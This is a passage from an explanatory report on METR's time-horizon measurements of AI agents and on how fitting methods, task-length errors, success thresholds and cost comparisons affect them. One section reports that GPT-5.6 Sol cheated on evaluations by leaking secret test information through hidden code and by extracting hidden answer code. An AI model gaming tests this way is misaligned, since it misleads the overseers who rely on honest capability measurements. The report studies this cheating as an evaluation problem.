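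For weak systems, the error had the opposite effect and lowered the estimated horizon. A system that succeeds on 15% of one-hour tasks has a horizon of about 8 minutes if its slope is 0.6, but only 5 minutes if its slope is 0.5. The error therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new systems. METR fixed it by making the penalty too small relative to the data to have any practical effect.

#### The choice of curve

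In the same month, METR published a note on how much other modelling choices affect the results. One problem is that its formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real systems occasionally fail them. The fitting process heavily penalises a curve for failures it predicts to be very unlikely, so these failures make the best-fitting curve flatter, which gives a strong system a longer horizon.

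Mistakes on easy tasks can raise a model's measured time horizon. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded in every attempt at tasks that take people under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One capped every system's chance of success at 99.5%, however short the task. Another gave every system the same slope, and some did not assume the formula's shape. These alternatives lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

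To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The version with a common slope did best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of a little over 8 hours.

#### Errors in task length

Uncertain task lengths also affect the longest horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual baseliners' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The length of a task labelled 24 hours is more likely to be overestimated than underestimated, because the longest labels in the suite include its largest overestimates. If the longest tasks are shorter than their labels, a system that solves them appears more capable than it is.

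METR estimated the size of this effect by adding random errors to the task lengths. The added errors raised Opus 4.6's horizon on average, so METR extrapolated backwards and estimated that the horizon without any errors would be 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. METR has little confidence in the exact figure, because the same amount of added error raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150% in individual simulations. It considers any reduction from 0% to 60% possible.

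A simpler check was to treat every task labelled longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent systems' horizons by only 10% to 15%, so a few greatly overestimated tasks cannot explain all of the recent growth. However, METR's note did not adjust for baseliners' failed attempts, which makes the estimated horizons too short.

#### Tasks available to the public

About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, so an AI company could in principle train on them. For most systems, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. For Opus 4.6, it reduces the horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

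Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour machine-learning problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at training a small language model to chat, a problem Opus 4.5 had always failed. On three other problems, success rates rose from 25–50% to 86–100%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model also does well on other problems that involve making a program faster or better. METR therefore thinks the scores are probably genuine, and that the 40% drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon. So Goel's objection about one-to-four-hour tasks also applies to longer ones.

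Most of METR's alternative analyses produced horizons within the interval of 5 to 66 hours, but generally well below 12 hours. When METR combined two of the changes, leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors in task length, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR still considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the statistical method.

### The update of November 2026

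By early 2026, some people at METR doubted that new tasks could keep up with AI systems. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member mentions AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run). The results were imperfect, but the work would have taken people weeks or months. The author thought METR's evaluation team might struggle to create similar software tasks that could measure time horizons through the end of the year.

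METR released its next update, sometimes called TH2, on 20 November. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the measurement problem in their title, which ends "and are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks much longer than those in TH1.1, and Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates.

The available figures for current horizons come from press reports. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information, a technology news site, for the claim that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the horizon of the best systems is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update also included tests of judgment, on which the systems did less well.

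A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. This is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for systems since 2024, but it does not establish that progress has slowed, because the tasks are different and the January figure predates the correction to the fitting method.

The uncertainty about earlier systems also affects estimates of recent growth. GPT-6 Astra was released seven months after Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the horizon doubled about 1.7 times between the two, or once every four months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was instead 7 hours 38 minutes, METR's adjusted figure, it doubled 2.4 times, or about once every three months. Both calculations ignore possible errors in the lengths of the new tasks. If expert estimates are as inaccurate for these as for the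 older ones, a task labelled 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160.

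## How the required success rate changes the result

METR's headline horizons use a 50% success rate by convention. At that rate the log-odds are zero, so the slope drops out of the formula, but at any other rate the horizon also depends on the slope.

To find the horizon at a higher rate, divide the log-odds of that rate by the slope. This gives the number of times the task length must halve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.39. With a slope of 0.6, the task has to be 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.31 halvings shorter, a factor of about 5. The same calculation for other rates gives:

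| Required success rate | Log-odds | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Horizon if the 50% horizon is two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 2 hours |
| 80% | 1.39 | 5 | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 2.20 | 13 | 9.5 minutes |
| 95% | 2.94 | 30 | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 200 | 36 seconds |

The 95% and 99% rows are extrapolations from the curve, not measurements. METR has too few results to distinguish a 99% success rate on very short tasks from a 97% one, so those figures come almost entirely from the formula. They are also very sensitive to the slope. The 99% horizon is nearly 600 times shorter than the 50% horizon with a slope of 0.5, but only 14 times shorter with a slope of 1.2.

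### Published horizons at 50% and 80%

In METR's original study, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which matches a slope of about 0.6. The gap is wider for some newer systems. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted new curves to METR's public data for the enlarged suite. The table shows the 50% horizons from those curves and the 80% horizons that their slopes imply:

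| System | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 hours 1 minute | 42 minutes | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 54 minutes | 52 minutes | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 5 hours 36 minutes | 68 minutes | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 hours 45 minutes | 63 minutes | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 4 minutes | 68 minutes | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 9 minutes | 8.0 |

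Zhao selects and weights the runs differently from METR, so Zhao's 50% horizons differ from METR's official ones. But for Opus 4.6, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is much the same in METR's own figures. METR's March note on modelling choices (METR, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes.

Opus 4.6 has twice the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at a 50% success rate, but the two have the same horizon at 80%. Someone who needs work to succeed four times out of five would therefore see no progress between these systems.

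The fitting method probably causes part of this widening gap. Occasional failures on very easy tasks lengthen a strong system's 50% horizon and shorten its 80% horizon. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, and the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon dropped from about 10 to less than 5.

Errors in the task lengths also lower the 80% horizon. If a task labelled 20 minutes actually takes people two hours, a system's failures on it look like unreliability on short work. METR estimates that correcting these errors would raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%. It adjusted Opus 4.6's horizons for these errors under four versions of the curve, with and without the public tasks. In all eight cases, the 50% horizon was 4 to 6 times as long as the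 80% horizon. A factor of 5 is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for Opus 4.6 too, and the factor of 10 is due in large part to the standard curve.

The threshold had little effect on the measured speed of progress in the original study. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 204 days at 80% and 207 days at 50%. If the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon and both keep doubling at the same rate, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind. It would reach any given length about 16 months later with a seven-month doubling time, or about 9 months later with a four-month doubling time.

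### Half the attempts or half the tasks

A system with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might have an even chance of solving each task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. METR's curve would be the same in both cases.

Suppose each system gets 90 tasks, and the user can recognise a correct result and ask for another attempt after a failure. The coin-tossing system solves about 45 tasks at the first attempt, 68 within two attempts and 87 within five. The other system solves 45 at the first attempt and none of the rest on later attempts.

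GPT-5 falls between the two. METR found that it always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each mixed task, it would solve about 45 of the 90 tasks on the first attempt, 52 or 53 within two attempts and 59 within five. Retrying would help, but much less than if GPT-5 had an even chance on every task.

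The limit of 60 tasks depends partly on the number of attempts. METR usually makes six to eight attempts at a task, and a system with a 10% chance of success would fail six times in a row more than half the time. GPT-5 might solve some of the tasks it "always" fails if it had twenty attempts. Extra attempts are only useful if checking the results is quick. METR's tasks come with scoring programs, but a manager may need an hour to find out whether two hours' worth of work is correct.

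A system that always solves the same half of its tasks can be better for a user who cannot check the results than one that has a 50% chance of solving each task. If the tasks the first system solves share a recognisable feature, the user can learn to delegate those and keep the others. The second system is equally likely to fail on any task, so the user cannot learn which ones to delegate.

In METR's data, a system's repeated attempts at the same task often seem to have the same outcome. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that all of a system's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under their model if the attempts were independent. In a 2026 preprint that Zhao describes, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría calculated that the task length at which a system has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is about 2.4 times shorter than the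 ordinary horizon. If every task of a given length had the same chance of success, a 50% chance of four successes in a row would require an 84% chance on each attempt, and with a slope of 0.6 the horizon would be almost seven times shorter. If a system either always or never solved a given task, the horizon would be no shorter.

### Reliability beyond 80%

In May 2026, after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" the chart by exceeding what METR could measure. Marcus replied that this was true only at an arbitrary 50% success rate. The same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. He sees reliability as the key problem with generative AI and argues that a graph requiring only 50% success "does not address reliable performance."

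Marcus is right that there is room left to measure progress at 80%, because an 80% horizon of one or two hours falls in a range where METR has many more tasks than it does beyond 16 hours. His broader claim goes too far, because 80% horizons have also grown a great deal since 2019, which means the systems have become more reliable on tasks of a fixed length. But he is right that there are no data at 95% or 99% success, and many jobs need that reliability. For example, a program that handles 1,000 customer payments a day with 99% success gets ten wrong each day.

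METR gives several reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of method and on any faulty tasks.

The number of tasks is a serious obstacle to measuring horizons at high success rates. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a researcher needs about 300 independent successes with no failures, all on tasks of similar length. METR's enlarged suite has 228 tasks of all lengths, and repeated attempts at one task are far from independent. Faulty tasks are an equally serious obstacle. If one task in 50 has a scoring error that makes it impossible to pass, even a perfect system can't score above 98%. The same errors would hardly affect a 50% horizon.

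METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are similar. That is plausible, but 99% is a large extrapolation from 80%. With a slope of 0.6, task length must halve 2.3 times to raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, and another 5.3 times to reach 99%.

### A constant risk of failure

A theory of why systems fail on long tasks might make the curve's shape at high success rates easier to predict. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple one, in which the system runs the same risk of failing for every minute that a person would need for the task.

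Such a rule would make sense if a long task were a chain of steps and a mistake in any of them ruined the whole. A system that gets through one hour's worth of steps half the time would get through two hours' worth a quarter of the time and three hours' worth an eighth of the time. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls the 50% horizon the system's half-life. In symbols:

chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ 50% horizon)

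Setting the chance to 0.8 and taking logarithms of both sides gives an 80% horizon of ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 50% horizon is therefore about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. As a check, three stretches of work that each have an 80% chance of success have a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% chance of all succeeding.

METR's measured ratios of 4 to 6 are larger than the 3.1 that Ord's rule predicts. This means a system fails more often on short tasks than the rule predicts, and less often on long ones.

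Hamilton (2026) tested a more flexible rule by fitting Weibull curves, which engineers and medical statisticians use to study failure and survival. The hazard is the risk of failing in the next minute after getting this far, and a shape parameter, k, determines how it changes over time. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so whatever has survived the early period will probably last.

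Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI system, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Newer systems had a lower hazard overall but showed no clear trend in k. In 2026 Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. He was persuaded because k was below 1 for every system. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

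The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as METR's own. Of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared, seven favoured one curve and seven the other, and a joint analysis slightly favoured METR's. Between success rates of 20% and 80% the two curves give almost the same horizons. At higher rates they separate. For a system with a two-hour horizon at 50%, the three rules give:

| Required success rate | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Constant hazard | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
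|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 minutes | 39 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 9 minutes | 94 seconds |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 104 seconds | 6 seconds |

The longest of these horizons is about twice the shortest at 80% success and 17 times the shortest at 99%. When the curves are fitted to real data, Ord's Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain." Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

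### What repeated attempts can show

Zhao shows in a November 2026 paper that a success curve cannot support the conclusion that a system becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the further it gets through a task. Ord and Hamilton draw this conclusion from a falling hazard. If it is true, someone supervising an eight-hour job could relax after the first few hours.

METR compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, and some tasks are harder than others of the same length. This can make the hazard appear to fall with task length even if it is constant within every task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. On one-hour tasks, the system solves 92% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones, or 58% overall. On eight-hour tasks, it solves half of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or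 25% overall. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a 58% success rate at one hour would imply only about 1% at eight hours. The averages alone would therefore suggest a hazard that falls steeply as tasks get longer.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao works out its extent. In a standard model where tasks differ in difficulty, METR's curve sets a lower limit on k but no upper limit. If a system's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for all six systems in the table of refitted curves, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and more data of the same kind would not show which.

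Repeated attempts at the same task can show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling. In Zhao's model, the chance of succeeding twice at a task equals the chance of succeeding once at a task with double the total risk. With a constant hazard, double the risk means double the length, so a system should succeed twice on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. The matching length is less than two hours if the hazard rises during a task, because the risk doubles before the length does, and more than two hours if the hazard falls.

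On METR's original suite, the matching length for GPT-5 was about 1 hour 14 minutes, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao calculated this from attempts made at different times, because attempts launched together may share a fault and so have the same outcome for reasons unrelated to the task. The same test gave a rising hazard for the five strongest systems on that suite. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any system in the main analyses of either suite.

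The enlarged suite makes the case for a rising hazard less secure. Using all pairs of attempts, Zhao found it for nine of the ten strongest systems. When the analysis included only tasks that people had actually completed under timed conditions, it found a clear rise for none of the ten. The result also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that attempts at a task are otherwise independent. Zhao could not verify either assumption. (AI assistants did much of the mathematics, which Zhao reports having checked.)

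Even if the estimate is right, it has two possible explanations. Mistakes may compound, so that a system becomes more likely to fail the longer it works. Or human time may be a loose guide to difficulty, so that a task that takes people twice as long poses more than twice the risk to an AI system from the start. Researchers could distinguish between these by giving systems the first hour, the first two hours and the whole of the same task, several times each. Until they do, a supervisor cannot use Hamilton's curves or Zhao's tests to decide whether it is safe to stop watching halfway through. METR's curve can still describe average success on tasks of a given length, because that does not require knowing what happens within each task.

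### When cheating counts as success

All these calculations assume that each attempt either succeeds or fails. That was often disputable for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) reported on in June 2026. METR detected cheating by this model more often than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software for running AI agents.

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment, or by using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

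| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is almost as large as the ratio between a 50% horizon and a 95% horizon when the slope is 0.6.

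Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of useful work, because an employer who asks for a faster program gains nothing from one that cheats on the speed test. But if cheating counts as failure, the result reflects the system's tendency to cheat as well as its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly, in which case 11.3 hours understates its ability. METR thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so changing a few sentences could change the same system's horizon.

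Discarding the attempts in which the system cheated is neutral only if it would otherwise have done as well on those tasks as on comparable ones where it did not cheat. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, most of the discarded attempts would have failed without cheating, and the remaining results overstate its ability. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which explains why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time human work.

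METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading systems in software and research.

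## Whether people have a time horizon of their own

METR's baseliners failed about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so a success curve can be fitted to their results too. Kwa and colleagues did this in an appendix to METR's paper, using the same method as for AI systems, and found a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has a horizon of about 110 minutes on the same suite, so by this measure it had overtaken skilled professionals at the kind of task METR collects.

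Kwa and colleagues reject that reading. They had expected a horizon of around eight hours, because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, and they consider the lower figure artificial. METR was trying to collect completion times, not to find out how often people would succeed if they persisted. Some baseliners lacked the expertise for their task, and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom or an interruption.

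The pay also gave baseliners a reason to give up. Suppose someone earning $60 an hour gets stuck on a task that takes four hours on average, and needs six more hours to finish it. They would earn $480 for those six hours, made up of $360 in pay and a $120 completion bonus. If they completed three two-hour tasks instead, they would earn $540, or $900 if they were also the fastest at all three.

AI systems also give up, and METR counts that against them. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed attempts by o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and attributed half to abandoning the task too soon. Unlike o1, a baseliner could leave for a better-paid task, and one who left might well have been able to finish. The 1.5-hour figure can't show how many of those who left could have finished.

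### Why success has no natural limit

Better pay would probably lengthen the baseliners' horizon, but it would not reveal a maximum length for human work. METR takes each task's length from people who completed it, and it checked that at least one person could do each task in the original suite. To measure the length of a new 100-hour task, METR would need someone to finish it, which would extend the human range to 100 hours.

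A task's length is measured only from the experts who complete it, so looking for the length at which those experts start to fail is circular. A task that every expert fails has no measured length. This problem doesn't arise when measuring AI systems, because their results aren't used to set the lengths.

The circularity is easiest to see in RE-Bench, where the pass mark is an average of people's scores after about eight hours. If scores are spread evenly around the average, half of those people pass. If METR had chosen much harder problems, the pass mark would have been lower and half would still have passed.

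### An expert, a deadline and a team

A programmer with unlimited time has no finite horizon on tasks whose lengths come from her own successful attempts. She succeeds at the 30-hour tasks as reliably as at the 30-minute ones, so her success curve is flat and never falls to 50%. She could have a finite horizon if the lengths came from other people's times, because longer tasks may be more likely to require skills she lacks, and more time would not remove that limit. Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could also technically have an infinite horizon.

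A randomly chosen professional with a deadline does have a finite horizon. Kwa and colleagues suggest that "a human given x hours" would naturally have a horizon of x hours. The rest of the curve can be calculated from the spread in baseliners' times, 80% of which METR puts within a factor of three of a task's length. If the logarithms of people's times follow a bell curve, and running out of time is the only way to fail, a professional with eight hours would have these chances:

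| Task length | Chance of finishing within eight hours |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 95% |
| 4 hours | 79% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 21% |

Giving the same person 16 hours instead of eight would double the horizon without any change in ability. If 30% of professionals lacked the skill to do the tasks however long they had, the eight-hour horizon would fall to about five hours. If more than half lacked the skill, a random professional would succeed less than half the time at every task length.

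On this calculation, an eight-hour deadline would stop only about 3% of people from finishing a 1.5-hour task, but on METR's curve, half of them fail. The true share is probably higher than 3%, because METR's spread comes mostly from successful attempts, which leaves out the slowest people. Even so, most of the failures must have had another cause, which fits METR's explanation that people gave up or lacked the expertise.

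A team can continue after any one member runs out of time. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, each contributor starts from the code that the last one left. METR (2026) estimates that 38 contributors put in about 1,650 hours between May 2024 and April 2026, roughly ten months of full-time work for one person. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two.

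Such a team has no finite horizon as long as it can keep recruiting people and nothing essential is lost in handovers. If each handover had a 5% chance of ruining the project beyond repair, the team would have about an even chance of surviving 13 handovers. With 14 eight-hour shifts, its horizon would be about 112 hours. Good notes and tests would lengthen it, and a deadline for the whole project would also limit it. Of the three cases, only the professional with a deadline must have a finite horizon, and whoever sets the deadline largely determines its length.

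### Where the success curves cross

People's success rates can still serve as a standard for AI systems even if people have no time horizon of their own. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes finding the crossover point, the task length at which people begin to succeed more often than an AI system. The post objects to METR's fixed 50% success rate because people may not meet it either. METR's curve for baseliners gives them only a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks, so a system that solved 30% of those tasks would outperform them.

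If both curves have the shape METR uses, the crossover point is:

log2 of the crossover point = (AI slope × log2 of the AI horizon − human slope × log2 of the human horizon) ÷ (AI slope − human slope)

The baseliners' curve has a horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of just under 0.39. GPT-5's curve on the original suite has a horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.58. The curves cross at about four and a half hours, where people and GPT-5 both succeed 36% of the time. People do better than GPT-5 only on tasks longer than that.

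For Claude Opus 4.5, the post calculated a crossover point of 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The model's slope was about 0.40, so close to the baseliners' that the formula divides by a number close to zero. If the slope had been 0.02 steeper, with the same 50% horizon, the crossover point would have been about 20 years. The post warns against reading much into the figure, since both curves are close to zero at such lengths. The data do support the conclusion that Opus 4.5 did better than METR's baseliners across the range of task lengths in the suite.

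The post then assumed that a hypothetical group of better-motivated people would succeed on half of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, but do no better on one-minute tasks. This assumption lowered Opus 4.5's crossover point by a factor of more than ten billion, to 35.9 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's crossover point fell from 440 minutes to 39.4, which moved it slightly ahead of Opus.

The crossover point had been doubling every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon took nearly seven months to double over the same period. The post argued that growth would accelerate until AI systems matched people at every task length, probably in 2026 or 2027. Measured against METR's actual baseliners, this happened early. METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.41 and a crossover point far longer than any real project. With METR's adjustment for failures on easy tasks, the crossover point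 is 100 to 130 hours, still several times longer than any task in the suite.

The same formula puts Opus 4.6's crossover point at six or seven hours when the model is compared with the better-motivated people the post imagined. That is a large advance on a model released three months earlier, whose crossover point was 36 minutes, but it is well short of matching people on tasks of every length. Both results are approximate, because METR tested Opus 4.6 on the enlarged suite and the baseliners' curve comes from the original one.

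### Comparing people and AI on the same budget

Success curves don't specify how much people and AI systems may spend on a task. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, current leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what it would cost to have people do them. For the price of one human attempt, an employer could therefore pay for about 33 AI attempts, or for one that runs much longer. Giving people and AI systems the same hours or money shows which of them accomplishes more.

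In 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues, who created RE-Bench, compared AI agents with human experts given different amounts of time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents. The researchers kept the best result from separate attempts totaling 32 hours, so no expert worked on one problem for 32 hours.

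Those results are for systems from 2024, and Opus 4.6 has since done far better on several of the problems. But the results still show why a single ratio between people and AI can be misleading, since the agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while people started slowly and kept improving.

#### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR turned this pattern into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets, and people are for larger ones. The measure uses the size of the improvement, so it doesn't need a pass mark, and it includes the cost of running experiments.

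METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, using its estimate that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The two contributors it interviewed and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed less closely on that figure than The Decoder's account suggests. The contributors recalled that six improvements took 142 hours and produced gains totalling 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Claude estimated about 10 hours, which became 16 only after METR multiplied it by 1.58 to bring it into line with the contributors' memories.

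METR then had six AI models work alone on the contest's code as it stood in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments, with access to 32 graphics processors. Because training times vary from run to run, METR re-ran the programs that seemed faster, many of them more than 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300.

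Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest figure. After spending $3,300, it had made the training about 1.3% faster, as much as $3,300 of human labour would have. Its final speedup was about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have produced a 4% speedup.

These figures depend heavily on the price of human progress. METR recalculated the two best models' horizons at other prices:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
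|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human price changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR argues that the comparison between models is more robust. The models rank in the same order at the two higher prices, but GPT-5.5 comes out ahead at the lowest. The right price is hard to settle because METR did not count the work behind the published research that contributors borrowed from, and it estimates that an original idea takes about eight times as much effort per 1% as a borrowed one.

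METR's setup probably made the agents look expensive, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most models' costs. Cheaper experiments might not have taken the agents much further, because their progress had slowed. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs." The test also covered only agents working alone, and a person assisted by an agent might do better than a person or an agent alone.

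#### When the curves never cross

An expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent. METR expected that at some point they would no longer do so, and by October 2026 this had happened on some tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and people plan machine-learning experiments. Each person or model decided what to try, and a separate AI agent, the same for all of them, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

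Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of eight tasks, and kept the best human attempt at each. Claude Opus 5.5 needed on average less than half as much computing as these best attempts to reach the same score. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts', including their pay. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 consistently outscored the best expert for less money, so they could not define an expenditure horizon within the budgets observed.

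These experts provide a stronger test of the forecast for 2026 or 2027 than METR's baseliners, who had reason to abandon long tasks. Half of the experts worked for 67 hours or more. Opus 5.5's lead over them supports the forecast for work of this kind, in which a quick and reliable score shows whether an experiment has helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, on four tasks, its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5.0 would compare with people working under the same restriction.

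## Whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI

METR's scale depends on the premise that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI systems. If this were false, there would be no reason to expect success rates to fall as tasks get longer, and a two-hour horizon would not describe what a system can do.

A task can take a long time for quite different reasons. Each of these takes a person about an hour:

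- filling in 60 simple forms
- finding the one trick that solves a hard mathematics problem
- typing out 3,000 words from scanned pages
- starting a 55-minute calculation, waiting for it to finish and noting the result
- looking through 60 log files for the one that records a fault

All five tasks take people the same amount of time. A system that fills in each form correctly 99% of the time completes all 60 correctly in only 55% of attempts, so extra steps make the task harder. The mathematics problem depends on a single insight, and even a reliable system may fail if it lacks that insight. A program can do the typing in seconds, and waiting requires no ability. The log files are easy to check if a search for the word "error" finds the fault, but laborious if the fault has no fixed wording.

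Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and better use of tools. These improvements help with tasks that have many steps or difficult steps. A task that takes a long time only because of typing or waiting requires little of these abilities, so a system could complete it well before its time horizon reached that length.

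### Tasks that split into pieces

METR requires each task to be a coherent unit of work that people can't trivially split into independent pieces, because combining such pieces can make a task's length misleading. If a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counted as one 1,000-hour task, a system that solved each problem 99.9% of the time would get all thousand right in only 37% of attempts, even though it could do almost all of the work.

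The rule also applies to searching for a few facts in ten million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would take 667 hours to read them, or about four months of full-time work. A hundred people could each read 100,000 words and finish within a day, and a hundred copies of an AI model could split the text the same way. The search would take one person four months because there is so much text, even if no part of the work were difficult.

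People can't divide up debugging this way if each fault hides the next. A second programmer can't start on the seventh fault until someone has repaired the first six, and a bad early repair can spoil all the work after it.

#### Long tasks made of small steps

Some tasks satisfy METR's rule but are still easy to break up. Their pieces must be done in order, but each is small, requires little knowledge of the rest and can be checked quickly. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post about software engineering (SWE), estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on such tasks than on METR's suite, provided the work needs no new ideas. The author had previously expected a factor of four and now thinks a factor well above 100 is plausible.

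The post's explanation is that an AI system can write a set of tests and keep changing its program until it passes. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the result, because the next round of tests exposes it. AI companies can also train their systems more easily on work that a program can score.

The factor of 20 is one person's estimate. More systematic evidence comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR. The AI system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation, and score its own version on visible tests. Epoch AI keeps about a third of the tests hidden, and the new program's output has to match the original's exactly on all of them.

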